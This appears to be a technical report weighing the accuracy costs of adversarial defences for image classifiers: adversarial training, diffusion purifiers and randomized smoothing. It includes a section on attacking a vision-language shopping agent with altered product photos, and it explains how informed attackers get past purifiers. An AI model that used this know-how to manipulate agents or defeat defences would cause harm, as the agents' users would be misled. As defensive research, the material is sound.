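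Measurements on real images at least partly support the data explanation. *Robust Alignment* reports that a WideResNet-28-10 given standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone scored 87.49% on clean images and 50.96% under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard, which was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, scores 4.7 points higher on clean images and 16.8 points higher under attack. Compared with the leaderboard's undefended network, the break-even share is 12.5% for the first model and 3.7% for the second. The two training recipes also differ in other ways, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

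More data doesn't always narrow the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on handwritten digits, but that the ordinary network overtook the defended one as the set grew. This fits their explanation, since a network needs many examples to learn weak features, and only the ordinary network can use them. They concede that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for standard datasets, but argue that today's networks get some of their accuracy from fragile features and will lose it if training removes those features.

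### Choosing the training ε

A developer can limit the loss of clean accuracy by training against smaller perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at three perturbation sizes (ε) and attacked each version at the ε used to train it. They also tried batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The undefended network scored 92.20% on clean images and less than 1% under each attack.

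| Training and attack ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial batches: clean / attacked | Break-even (k = 1) | Half-and-half batches: clean / attacked | Break-even (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% / 69.92% | 3.6% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 2.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% / 57.79% | 8.9% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% / 41.93% | 23.1% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 16.6% |

Quadrupling ε raises the break-even share about sixfold, because a larger ε reduces clean accuracy more and lets more attacks succeed. Defending against very small perturbations can reduce clean accuracy only slightly. At an ℓ2 limit of 20/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.43 points and raised adversarial accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70%, so it breaks even at an attack share of 1.1%.

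Half-and-half batches give a lower break-even share than fully adversarial batches at every ε in the table. At 8/255, half-and-half batches are the best choice when the attack share is between 16.6% and about 54%. Fully adversarial batches are better above that range.

### The weight β in TRADES

Zhang and colleagues offer finer control. They start from the fact that a model fails on an attacked picture either because it would have got the picture wrong anyway or because the picture, though correctly classified, lies within ε of the decision boundary. In this report's terms, the share of pictures in the second group is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy, or 41.5 points for Mądry and colleagues' network under 20-step PGD. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each source of error:

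min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here f(x) is the model's output, a probability for each class, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards the correct answer on the clean picture. The second penalizes any large difference between the outputs on the clean picture and its worst perturbed version. A larger β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) puts more weight on the second term. This term doesn't depend on the correct answer, so unlabelled pictures can also help train the model.

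They measured clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, using ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The table below shows six of these settings. Its last two columns give the attack share at which each setting becomes better than the one in the row above. The first row is compared with an undefended ResNet-18, which Bunzel lists at 93.02% clean accuracy and which should get almost nothing right under attack.

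| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Better than row above from (k = 1) | Better than row above from (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 26.8% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 33.6% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 49.1% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 68.4% | 17.8% |

Unlike in the artificial task, each point of clean accuracy given up gains steadily less adversarial accuracy. Giving up the first 1.7 points adds 26.5 points of adversarial accuracy, while giving up the last 2.1 adds only one. If all errors are equally bad, β = 5 makes sense only when more than two-thirds of inputs are attacks. Researchers competing on adversarial accuracy have a reason to choose such settings, but few applications call for them.

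These figures would be lower under a stronger attack. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with β = 1 had 45.58% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 40.32% under AutoAttack.

The clean accuracy lost per point of adversarial accuracy gained also depends on the network and the task. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 7.5. On ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 6.0. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised adversarial accuracy by 4.6 points.

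### The cost across 186 published models

Individual papers can be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at many models at once. The average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points that Bunzel found in VanillaBench come from four RobustBench tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation limit. Those losses are relative to undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and Bunzel also compares the defended models with the best undefended model for each dataset. Assuming that undefended models score zero under attack, the mean accuracies give these break-even shares at equal error costs:

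| Track | Models | Mean adversarial accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost, same design | Break-even, same design | Break-even, best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 12% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 35% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 15% | 28% |

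If an error on an attacked input counts ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same-design shares fall to 1.4%, 0.5%, 5.2% and 1.8%.

The comparison with the same design isolates the effect of adversarial training. The last column is more relevant to a company that could otherwise deploy the best undefended model, although some of those models are very large. Both columns are averages over published models, including some from 2018 and 2019, and a developer can choose a better model than the average. The strongest model in the ℓ2 track, for instance, scores 95.51% on clean inputs and 87.28% under attack. Its clean accuracy is slightly above Bunzel's figure for a related undefended design.

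The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high. CIFAR-100 has pictures like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and many of its robust models use designs for which nobody has published an undefended accuracy, so Bunzel substitutes a related design. For the strongest CIFAR-100 model, the reported gap of 20.21 points implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34%, which is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten models whose exact design has a published undefended accuracy lose 13.96 points on average, which gives a break-even share of about 30%, still much higher than for CIFAR-10.

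The assumption that undefended models score zero is well supported for ℓ∞ attacks. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, attacked three undefended image models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and all three scored 0.00%. The assumption is less exact for ℓ2 attacks. Tsipras and colleagues' undefended network kept 8.80% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 80/255 and 3.30% at 320/255, and the track's limit of 0.5 lies between those limits. Allowing for this raises the ℓ2 break-even share from 4.4% to between 4.5% and 5%.

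Wang, Ding and Wang also measured the same networks before and after adversarial training, which avoids the problem of matching designs. One network, the vision transformer ViT-B, had been pretrained on ImageNet before they adapted it to each dataset. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 96.26% to 85.04% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 41.16%, for a break-even share of 21%. On CIFAR-100 the share was 49%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, clean accuracy fell by 22.12 points and adversarial accuracy reached only 14.92%, so adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 60% of inputs were attacks.

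### What newer training methods gain

Most recent work tries to improve clean and adversarial accuracy at once. In a method called Generalist, Wang, Mo and colleagues train two copies of a network, one on clean images and the other on adversarial ones, and keep a running average of their parameters. Late in training, both copies periodically restart from the average. The final model is the average, so it is no larger than a single network.

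*Robust Alignment* instead varies the size of the perturbation from picture to picture. It starts from an experiment on pictures whose predicted label a standard attack could change with only a tenth of the usual ε. Changing the perturbation size for these pictures during training hardly affected adversarial accuracy but did affect clean accuracy. Its method, RAAT, therefore gives these pictures smaller perturbations. It also adds a term that encourages the model's output to change smoothly between perturbed versions of a picture.

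The table compares both methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, again using 93.02% for the undefended network.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Break-even (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, by Wang, Mo and colleagues | 84.32% | 44.37% | 16.4% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% | 7.9% |
| Standard, in *Robust Alignment* | 82.92% | 46.74% | 17.8% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 16.3% |

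Generalist halves the break-even share, almost entirely by recovering clean accuracy. Its gain in adversarial accuracy is less certain, because the standard adversarial training in *Robust Alignment* did slightly better than Generalist under attack. RAAT improves both clean and adversarial accuracy by about a point. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, RAAT would be better than Generalist only if about three-quarters or more of inputs were attacks.

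The gains vary with the network and dataset. On WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy by 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs, and adversarial accuracy by 0.8 points. On ImageNet, Generalist improved a ResNet-50 from 64.02% to 65.48% on clean images and from 34.96% to 35.88% under AutoAttack. These gains under attack are all much smaller than the 17-point difference between the two WideResNets trained with and without synthetic images, so a developer with a limited budget should probably look for more training data first.

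Other work aims to reduce the resources that adversarial training needs. Wang, Ding and Wang found that a small fraction of ViT-B's parameters received most of the adversarial training signal, and then trained only those, less than 4% of the total. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 41.16% to 41.61%, but clean accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points. Peak memory fell from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB, but training was no faster. They acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

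### Attacks that differ from the training attack

In the results so far, the attacker used the same norm and ε as the developer did in training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with smaller perturbations than those used in training, accuracy was the same or higher. With larger perturbations it fell, and for handwritten digits it dropped sharply just past the training ε.

A network trained at a large ε loses the same clean accuracy however small the real attacks turn out to be, so a smaller ε can be the better choice. Suppose that attacks on Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks never go beyond 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 can't score above its clean accuracy of 79.57% on attacked pictures. Even at that accuracy, it would do better overall than the network trained at 2/255 only if more than 51% of inputs were attacks.

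Training against one norm gives partial protection against another. Wang, Mo and colleagues' standard WideResNet-32-10, trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, scored 53.97% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of about 0.5. Generalist allows a more direct test because its two copies can train on different inputs. With one copy trained on clean images and the other on ℓ∞ attacks, the same architecture scored 91.03% on clean images, 52.91% under ℓ∞ attack and 58.95% under ℓ2 attack. Replacing the clean copy with one trained on ℓ2 attacks changed these scores to 88.10%, 53.29% and 68.07%. The second version loses 2.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 9.1 points against ℓ2 attacks. If all attacks were ℓ2 attacks and all errors were equally harmful, it would be the better choice when more than about 24% of inputs were attacked.

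Attackers who can't see the model do much less damage. Perturbations that Mądry and colleagues computed on an undefended copy of their network left the defended network with at least 85.6% accuracy, compared with 87.3% on clean pictures. Perturbations computed on a separately trained defended copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, still well above the 45.8% it scored when they attacked it directly.

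Adversarial training gives no general protection against poor picture quality. Wang, Ding and Wang tested ViT-B on CIFAR-10 pictures with severe corruptions such as noise and blur. Without an attack, the undefended network scored 77.01% and the adversarially trained one 69.58%. The trained network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was also lower on the corrupted pictures, at 25.21% compared with 43.60% on the normal test pictures. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack from 35.20% to 19.50% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 2.57%. If mistakes on attacked and unattacked pictures matter equally, it would be worth using in that case only if more than about 86% of the pictures were attacked.

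## Denoising: cleaning the input before an unchanged classifier

Developers can't use adversarial training if they can't retrain the classifier, perhaps because another company supplies it or because retraining would cost too much. They can put a denoiser D in front of the classifier f, so that the system returns f(D(x)) instead of f(x).

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. To make a denoiser, the developer trains the pair to rebuild clean pictures from corrupted copies. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the encoder learns to keep mainly the patterns that recur across pictures, such as the strokes of a digit. A perturbation doesn't fit these patterns, so it tends to disappear from the rebuilt picture.

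Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, used an autoencoder to clean images of handwritten digits, compressing each 28-by-28-pixel image to 16 numbers. This lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 95%, but raised accuracy from 23% to 84% under the single-step attack and from 20% to 65% under PGD. If all errors are equally bad, the autoencoder is worth using when more than 4.7% of inputs are single-step attacks or more than 6.3% are PGD attacks. However, the attacks were not designed to get past the autoencoder, and digits are easy to compress.

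The design works less well on detailed photographs. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put an autoencoder in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They then switched to a U-Net, whose direct links from encoder to decoder let fine detail bypass the compressed list. Their U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it instead of redrawing the whole picture. Clean accuracy with the U-Net was 75.3%.

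### Matching the classifier's features

The U-Net removed most of the perturbation but hardly helped the classifier. Under attack at 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without a denoiser. Liao and colleagues found that the small remaining distortion grew at each layer of the classifier. By the last layer, it was almost as large as it would have been without the denoiser.

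They therefore trained the denoiser on a different loss. Let x be the clean picture, x′ its attacked version and f_l(x) the classifier's output at layer l. The first U-Net minimized the pixel difference ‖x − D(x′)‖. The new one minimizes

‖f_l(x) − f_l(D(x′))‖,

the difference that remains late in the classifier. Training adjusts only D and needs no labels. In the version below, f_l is the set of class scores just before the classifier converts them to probabilities.

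| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack on the classifier, 4/255 | Attack on the classifier, 16/255 | Attack from another model, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

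The feature-guided denoiser loses half a point of clean accuracy and gains 55 to 61 points against attacks on the classifier, so the gain offsets the loss even when slightly less than 1% of inputs are attacks. Other researchers trained the network in the last row on adversarial examples computed against several models. It is slightly more accurate than the denoiser on clean images, so if errors on clean and attacked images count equally, the denoiser beats it only when more than about 6% of inputs are attacks at 16/255, or more than about 11% at 4/255.

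The denoiser also needed less training data than the adversarially trained network and was easy to reuse. It was trained on 30,000 photographs and their attacked versions, while the adversarially trained network used 1.2 million photographs. When Liao and colleagues moved the denoiser to a different classifier, a ResNet, it raised accuracy at 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. It also worked on 250 classes missing from its training data.

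The denoised pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser was partly adding its own perturbation, which pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

All these results depend on the attacker knowing the classifier but not the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call the attacks "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" is more accurate. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as one larger network, which may have weaknesses of its own.

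### Adding noise in order to remove it

Most recent denoisers use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. In training, the developer adds random noise of known strength to real pictures, and the model learns to recover the originals. An image generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A denoiser that uses a diffusion model, called a purifier, starts partway through this process, from a noisy version of the input.

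The developer first chooses a step t, which fixes how much noise to add. The system then computes

x_t = √α_t · (x + σ_t z), with σ_t² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. As t increases, α_t falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and the noise grows. Next, the diffusion model removes the noise, either in one jump or in many small steps. Finally, the unchanged classifier labels the result.

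Adding enough noise makes a clean image and its attacked version hard to tell apart, so the denoiser rebuilds much the same image from either. But the noise hides real detail as well as the perturbation, and the denoiser replaces both with whatever is typical of its training images. If the noise hides the features that separate two classes, the rebuilt image may belong to the wrong class.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error and illustrate it with one-dimensional data clustered around +1 and −1. The denoiser moves each noisy point to the cluster on the same side of zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries a point from +1 to the wrong side about 2% of the time, compared with 16% at a standard deviation of 1 and 31% at 2.

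The amount of noise therefore controls the trade-off, much as ε does in adversarial training, but the developer can change it without retraining. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as noise increased, while adversarial accuracy was highest at a moderate noise level. With too little noise, attacks were easier to compute, and with too much, the classifier misclassified many images even without an attack.

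### Low noise, high noise and four tasks

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured both ends of this range on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, in classification, segmentation (outlining each object), depth estimation and image retrieval. Attacks changed each value by at most 3/255. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 model under PGD. An "unaware" attacker knows the vision model but not the purifier, and an "informed" one knows the purifier and its noise level. Higher scores are better, except for depth error.

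| Denoising | Attacker | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 94.89% | 79.26 | 0.55 | 84.46 |
| Low noise | No attack | 95.54% | 79.03 | 0.58 | 83.82 |
| High noise | No attack | 80.60% | 61.30 | 0.79 | 62.03 |
| None | Attack | 0.0% | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.46 |
| Low noise | Unaware | 46.3% | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.66 |
| Low noise | Informed | 0.0% | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
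| High noise | Unaware | 79.4% | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.55 |
| High noise | Informed | 64.5% | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.58 |

Low-noise denoising has almost no effect on clean accuracy. It raised accuracy by 0.65 points in one test, lowered it by 0.40 points on the medium-sized model and raised it by 0.52 on the largest. But its protection is unreliable. Against attackers who didn't know about the denoiser, accuracy was 46.3% under PGD but only 9.2% and 2.2% under two other attacks. PGD reduced accuracy to zero when the attackers knew about the denoiser.

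High noise lowered clean accuracy by 14.3 points. Accuracy was about 79% under all three attacks when the attackers were unaware of the defence, and between 64.5% and 67.0% when they were informed. Using the PGD figures, high noise breaks even when 15.3% of inputs are attacked by unaware attackers, or 18.1% by informed ones. If an error on an attacked input counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, these shares fall to 1.8% and 2.2%. Belousov and colleagues describe high noise as effective against every attack they tried, but their informed attacks used little computation for such a random defence, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

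High noise harms the other tasks more than classification. It reduces the clean classification score by 15%, the segmentation score by 23% and the retrieval score by 27%, and it increases the depth error by 44%. A classifier can often still label a slightly redrawn object correctly, but segmentation needs the object's exact outline. In one example, the purifier removed a boat from the picture, which left the segmentation map empty. A developer who uses one purifier for several tasks should measure the loss on each.

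Informed attackers also need to know roughly how much noise the purifier adds. Attacks designed for high noise left the low-noise system at 93.1% accuracy, and attacks designed for low noise left the high-noise system at 79.8%, close to its clean accuracy. Attacks designed for the whole range of noise levels reduced the low-noise system to 34.2% and the high-noise system to 73.1%.

### Tests that account for the purifier

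Early tests of diffusion purifiers gave much higher adversarial accuracy than later ones. The original paper on DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 45.69%, with the same clean accuracy of 89%. With the lower figure, the attack share at which DiffPure breaks even with the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench rises from 7.5% to 11.2%.

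Du and colleagues give two reasons for the overestimate. A strong attack has to take every denoising step into account, which used to need too much memory, so testers relied on approximations that weakened the attack. The purifier is also random, so the system may classify the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which makes measurements from too few runs unreliable. *ADBM* (2024) had already described the earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient for similar reasons.

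An older kind of purifier, based on an energy-based model instead of a diffusion model, kept only 6.08% accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under an attack designed for such defences, although some newer purifiers did better. That attack could exceed the usual norm limits, so the 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 45.69%.

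Running the purifier many times and combining the answers recovers clean accuracy. With 50 purified copies of each picture, Du and colleagues measured 93.33% clean and 42.75% adversarial accuracy for DiffPure. The share of attacked inputs at which DiffPure breaks even with the undefended network then falls to 3.3%. The adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench, with 92.16% clean and 67.73% adversarial accuracy, overtakes DiffPure at a share of 4.5%. If all errors are equally serious, DiffPure is therefore the best of the three only between 3.3% and 4.5%, and measurement error could easily eliminate this narrow range.

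The purifier in *NADD* is meant to use more noise without altering the content as much. It adds heavy noise and then, early in the denoising, steers the image towards a random point in a ring around the input. The ring is close enough to the input to keep the content, but far enough away to avoid copying the perturbation. The steering has to stop before the denoising ends, or the model rebuilds the perturbation and adversarial accuracy drops almost to zero.

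On CIFAR-10, with the same classifier design, *NADD* gives 90.22% clean accuracy, 59.52% under PGD and 71.09% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues note that the AutoAttack figure beats the adversarially trained models in their comparison. But an attacker can choose the attack, so the lower PGD figure is the relevant one, and it is below those models' accuracy. The RobustBench network, which the comparison leaves out, has higher clean and adversarial accuracy than *NADD*.

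Purification looks stronger on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and attacks at 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report 76.23% clean and 44.23% adversarial accuracy, against 63.86% and 39.11% for the most robust adversarially trained model in their comparison. They tested only with AutoAttack, however, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial accuracy was 11.6 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. If AutoAttack overstates accuracy by as much on ImageNet, the purifier's adversarial accuracy would be lower than the adversarially trained model's. Its clean accuracy would still be about 12 points higher, which matters more when attacks are rare.

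Purifiers also don't have to be trained for a particular norm. *NADD* scores 93.26% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 81.03% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack in this case. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the best settings differ between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so a developer still has to decide which to prepare for.

### How much of the protection comes from randomness?

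Much of the usual robustness of diffusion-based purifiers seems to come from their unpredictability, which makes it harder to find a perturbation that works on every run. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker knowledge of the random noise the purifier would add, and found that the purifiers then showed little ability to remove perturbations.

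Retraining the classifier on purified images to recover clean accuracy can weaken a randomised defence, as Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. If the classifier gives the same answer whatever the random step does, that step no longer makes a difference to an attacker.

Their artificial example has one number per input, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses only the sign, and the defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. Suppose that the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and that the attacker can shift an input by 0.5. Of the inputs that the undefended classifier gets right, 82.2% stay right under attack. The defence raises this share to 85.6%. Adjusting the classifier to the added noise lowers it to 83.9%, and taking a vote over many noisy copies of each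 input brings it back to 82.2%.

These percentages exclude inputs the classifier gets wrong before any attack. When every input is counted, the defence lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 71.1% and adversarial accuracy from 69.2% to 60.9%, so it is never worth using in this example. The example shows how the protection disappears, but not that random defences are useful. In experiments on photographs, Gao and colleagues also found that robustness fell when they retrained classifiers on the defence's output. DiffPure's results fit the same pattern, since combining 50 runs raised clean accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by 2.9 points.

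Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because some purifiers that use no randomness also keep part of their accuracy. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested purifiers of this kind that compress and reconstruct a picture. One has an adjustable setting for how realistic the reconstruction looks. Under informed attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind it scored 16.3% at low realism and 34.5% at high realism. Räber and colleagues suggest that invented but plausible detail hides the perturbation and keeps the picture close to those the classifier saw in training. At 16/255, accuracy was below 10% at both settings.

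### Purifying what software agents see

A single altered photo on a page can mislead a software agent that shops online. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that processes images and text. The agent saw a shop page with five products and had to pick the one the user had asked for. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. Without a defence, the agent chose correctly on 93.0% of clean pages. On attacked pages it chose the attacker's product 43 times out of 60, so its accuracy was at most 28%.

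Three of the purifiers differ in how they set the noise. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds extra noise to the 15% of the image that the model responds to most strongly. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level for each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until it meets a stopping rule based on the image's features. Lin and colleagues compared them with a fixed noise level and JPEG compression.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
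|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DiffCAP | 92.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| SSNI | 90.5% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed noise level | 89.0% | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC, four steps | 90.0% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, more noise outside the selected area | 87.7% | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The informed-attacker results for SSNI and DiffCAP come from only 20 pages, and the other results under attack come from 60, so small differences mean little. DC and JPEG have the same clean accuracy, but DC is 47.5 points better against unaware attackers and 49.2 points better against informed ones, which is much too large a gap to be chance. The attack share at which DC breaks even with no defence is at most 4.8% if attackers are unaware and at most 9.3% if they are informed.

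How much noise to use depends on what the attacker knows. The noisier version of DC loses another 2.3 points of clean accuracy. It gains only 1.7 points against unaware attackers, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 57% of pages are attacks. Against informed attackers, it gains 23.3 points and is worthwhile above about 9%. However, the informed attacks may have stopped too early. When Lin and colleagues ran them for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for four-step DC.

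Purifying only part of the page to preserve clean accuracy made little difference. Removing DC's extra noise from the selected area changed clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and adversarial accuracy by 3.3 points, both within the margin of error. Applying the stronger noise to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points without improving robustness. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, clean accuracy fell as much as when they purified the whole page. Purifying everything except the photos lowered it by only 0.8 points. The agent bases its choice on the photos, so an attacker needs to alter them, and purifying them is also what lowers clean accuracy.

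Estimating the right noise level from each input, as SSNI does, didn't help either. A fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI kept 75.0% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defense, 18.3 points more than SSNI. The attacks looked enough like ordinary image content that SSNI's estimate barely changed.

Text is especially easy to damage. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Processing the photograph at full size in overlapping tiles and voting over 20 purified copies reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

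### The delay on every input

On an H100, a high-end graphics processor, Nguyen and colleagues found that purifying one ImageNet picture took 1.08 seconds with *NADD*, 4.13 with DiffPure, and 46.98 with a later version of DiffPure that runs the diffusion model eight times. A million pictures would take about 300 processor-hours with *NADD* and 13,000 with the slowest method. This computing time is part of the running cost e in the earlier break-even condition.

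Fewer denoising steps can be enough. Four-step DC took 1.05 seconds per pass on a shop page, compared with 45.57 seconds for the original 200-step version, though the agent needed four passes per page. Clean accuracy was the same for both versions, and adversarial accuracy was nearly the same. The effect of cutting steps also depends on how the noise is removed. *ADBM* reports that on CIFAR-10, going from 100 steps to one lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 17.58% with one method, but only from 93.50% to 91.80% with another. Adversarial accuracy with the second method stayed at about 41%.

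### When to choose a denoiser

A purifier is most useful when the developer can't retrain the classifier and a delay of a second or more is acceptable. It suits uploaded photographs that are checked overnight, but not video that a moving car has to act on at once. If retraining is possible, adversarial training is usually better against informed attackers, at least on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, purification may still be preferable when attacks are rare and clean accuracy matters most.

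The remaining consideration is how many attackers will know about the purifier or guess that it is there. If a fraction q of attacks come from informed attackers, the adversarial accuracy to use in the break-even formula is

r = (1 − q) · r_unaware + q · r_informed.

For four-step DC on shop pages, r falls from 87.5% at q = 0 to 72.5% at q = 0.5 and 57.5% at q = 1. For low-noise denoising of DINOv2 under PGD, r falls from 46.3% to 23.2% to zero at the same values of q. Low-noise denoising barely reduces clean accuracy, so it can be worth running even if it stops only careless attackers, provided it takes little computation.

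Keeping the purifier secret may not justify assuming a low q. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed against one publicly available purifier on other purifiers in front of the same classifier. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. An attacker who correctly guesses that a system uses a purifier may therefore do nearly as much damage as one who knows which purifier it uses.

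## Randomized smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

A purifier's measured accuracy under attack holds only until somebody finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing also adds noise to the input, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies, and the size of the majority limits what any attack can do. Let f be an ordinary classifier, x an input, z standard Gaussian noise and σ the noise level. The smoothed classifier is

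g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + σz) = c).

### From a vote to a radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same answer for every perturbed input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 6% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.06) is about −1.55, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55), or about 0.71. The vote therefore still returns "cat" under any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.71.

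The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes, where p_B is 10%. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The classifier that loses votes fastest, among all those that give "cat" 90% of the vote, has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, 1.28σ away from the picture. A perturbation of size 0.3 moves the cloud 0.6σ towards that boundary, and "cat" still gets 75% of the votes. The vote is tied only when the perturbation reaches 1.28σ, or 0.64. Every other classifier that starts with the same 90% keeps at least as many votes, so the proof doesn't depend on how f works and applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone can't justify a larger radius.

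### Why the guarantee is statistical

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability 1 − α. It uses one minus that bound for p_B, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on p_A).

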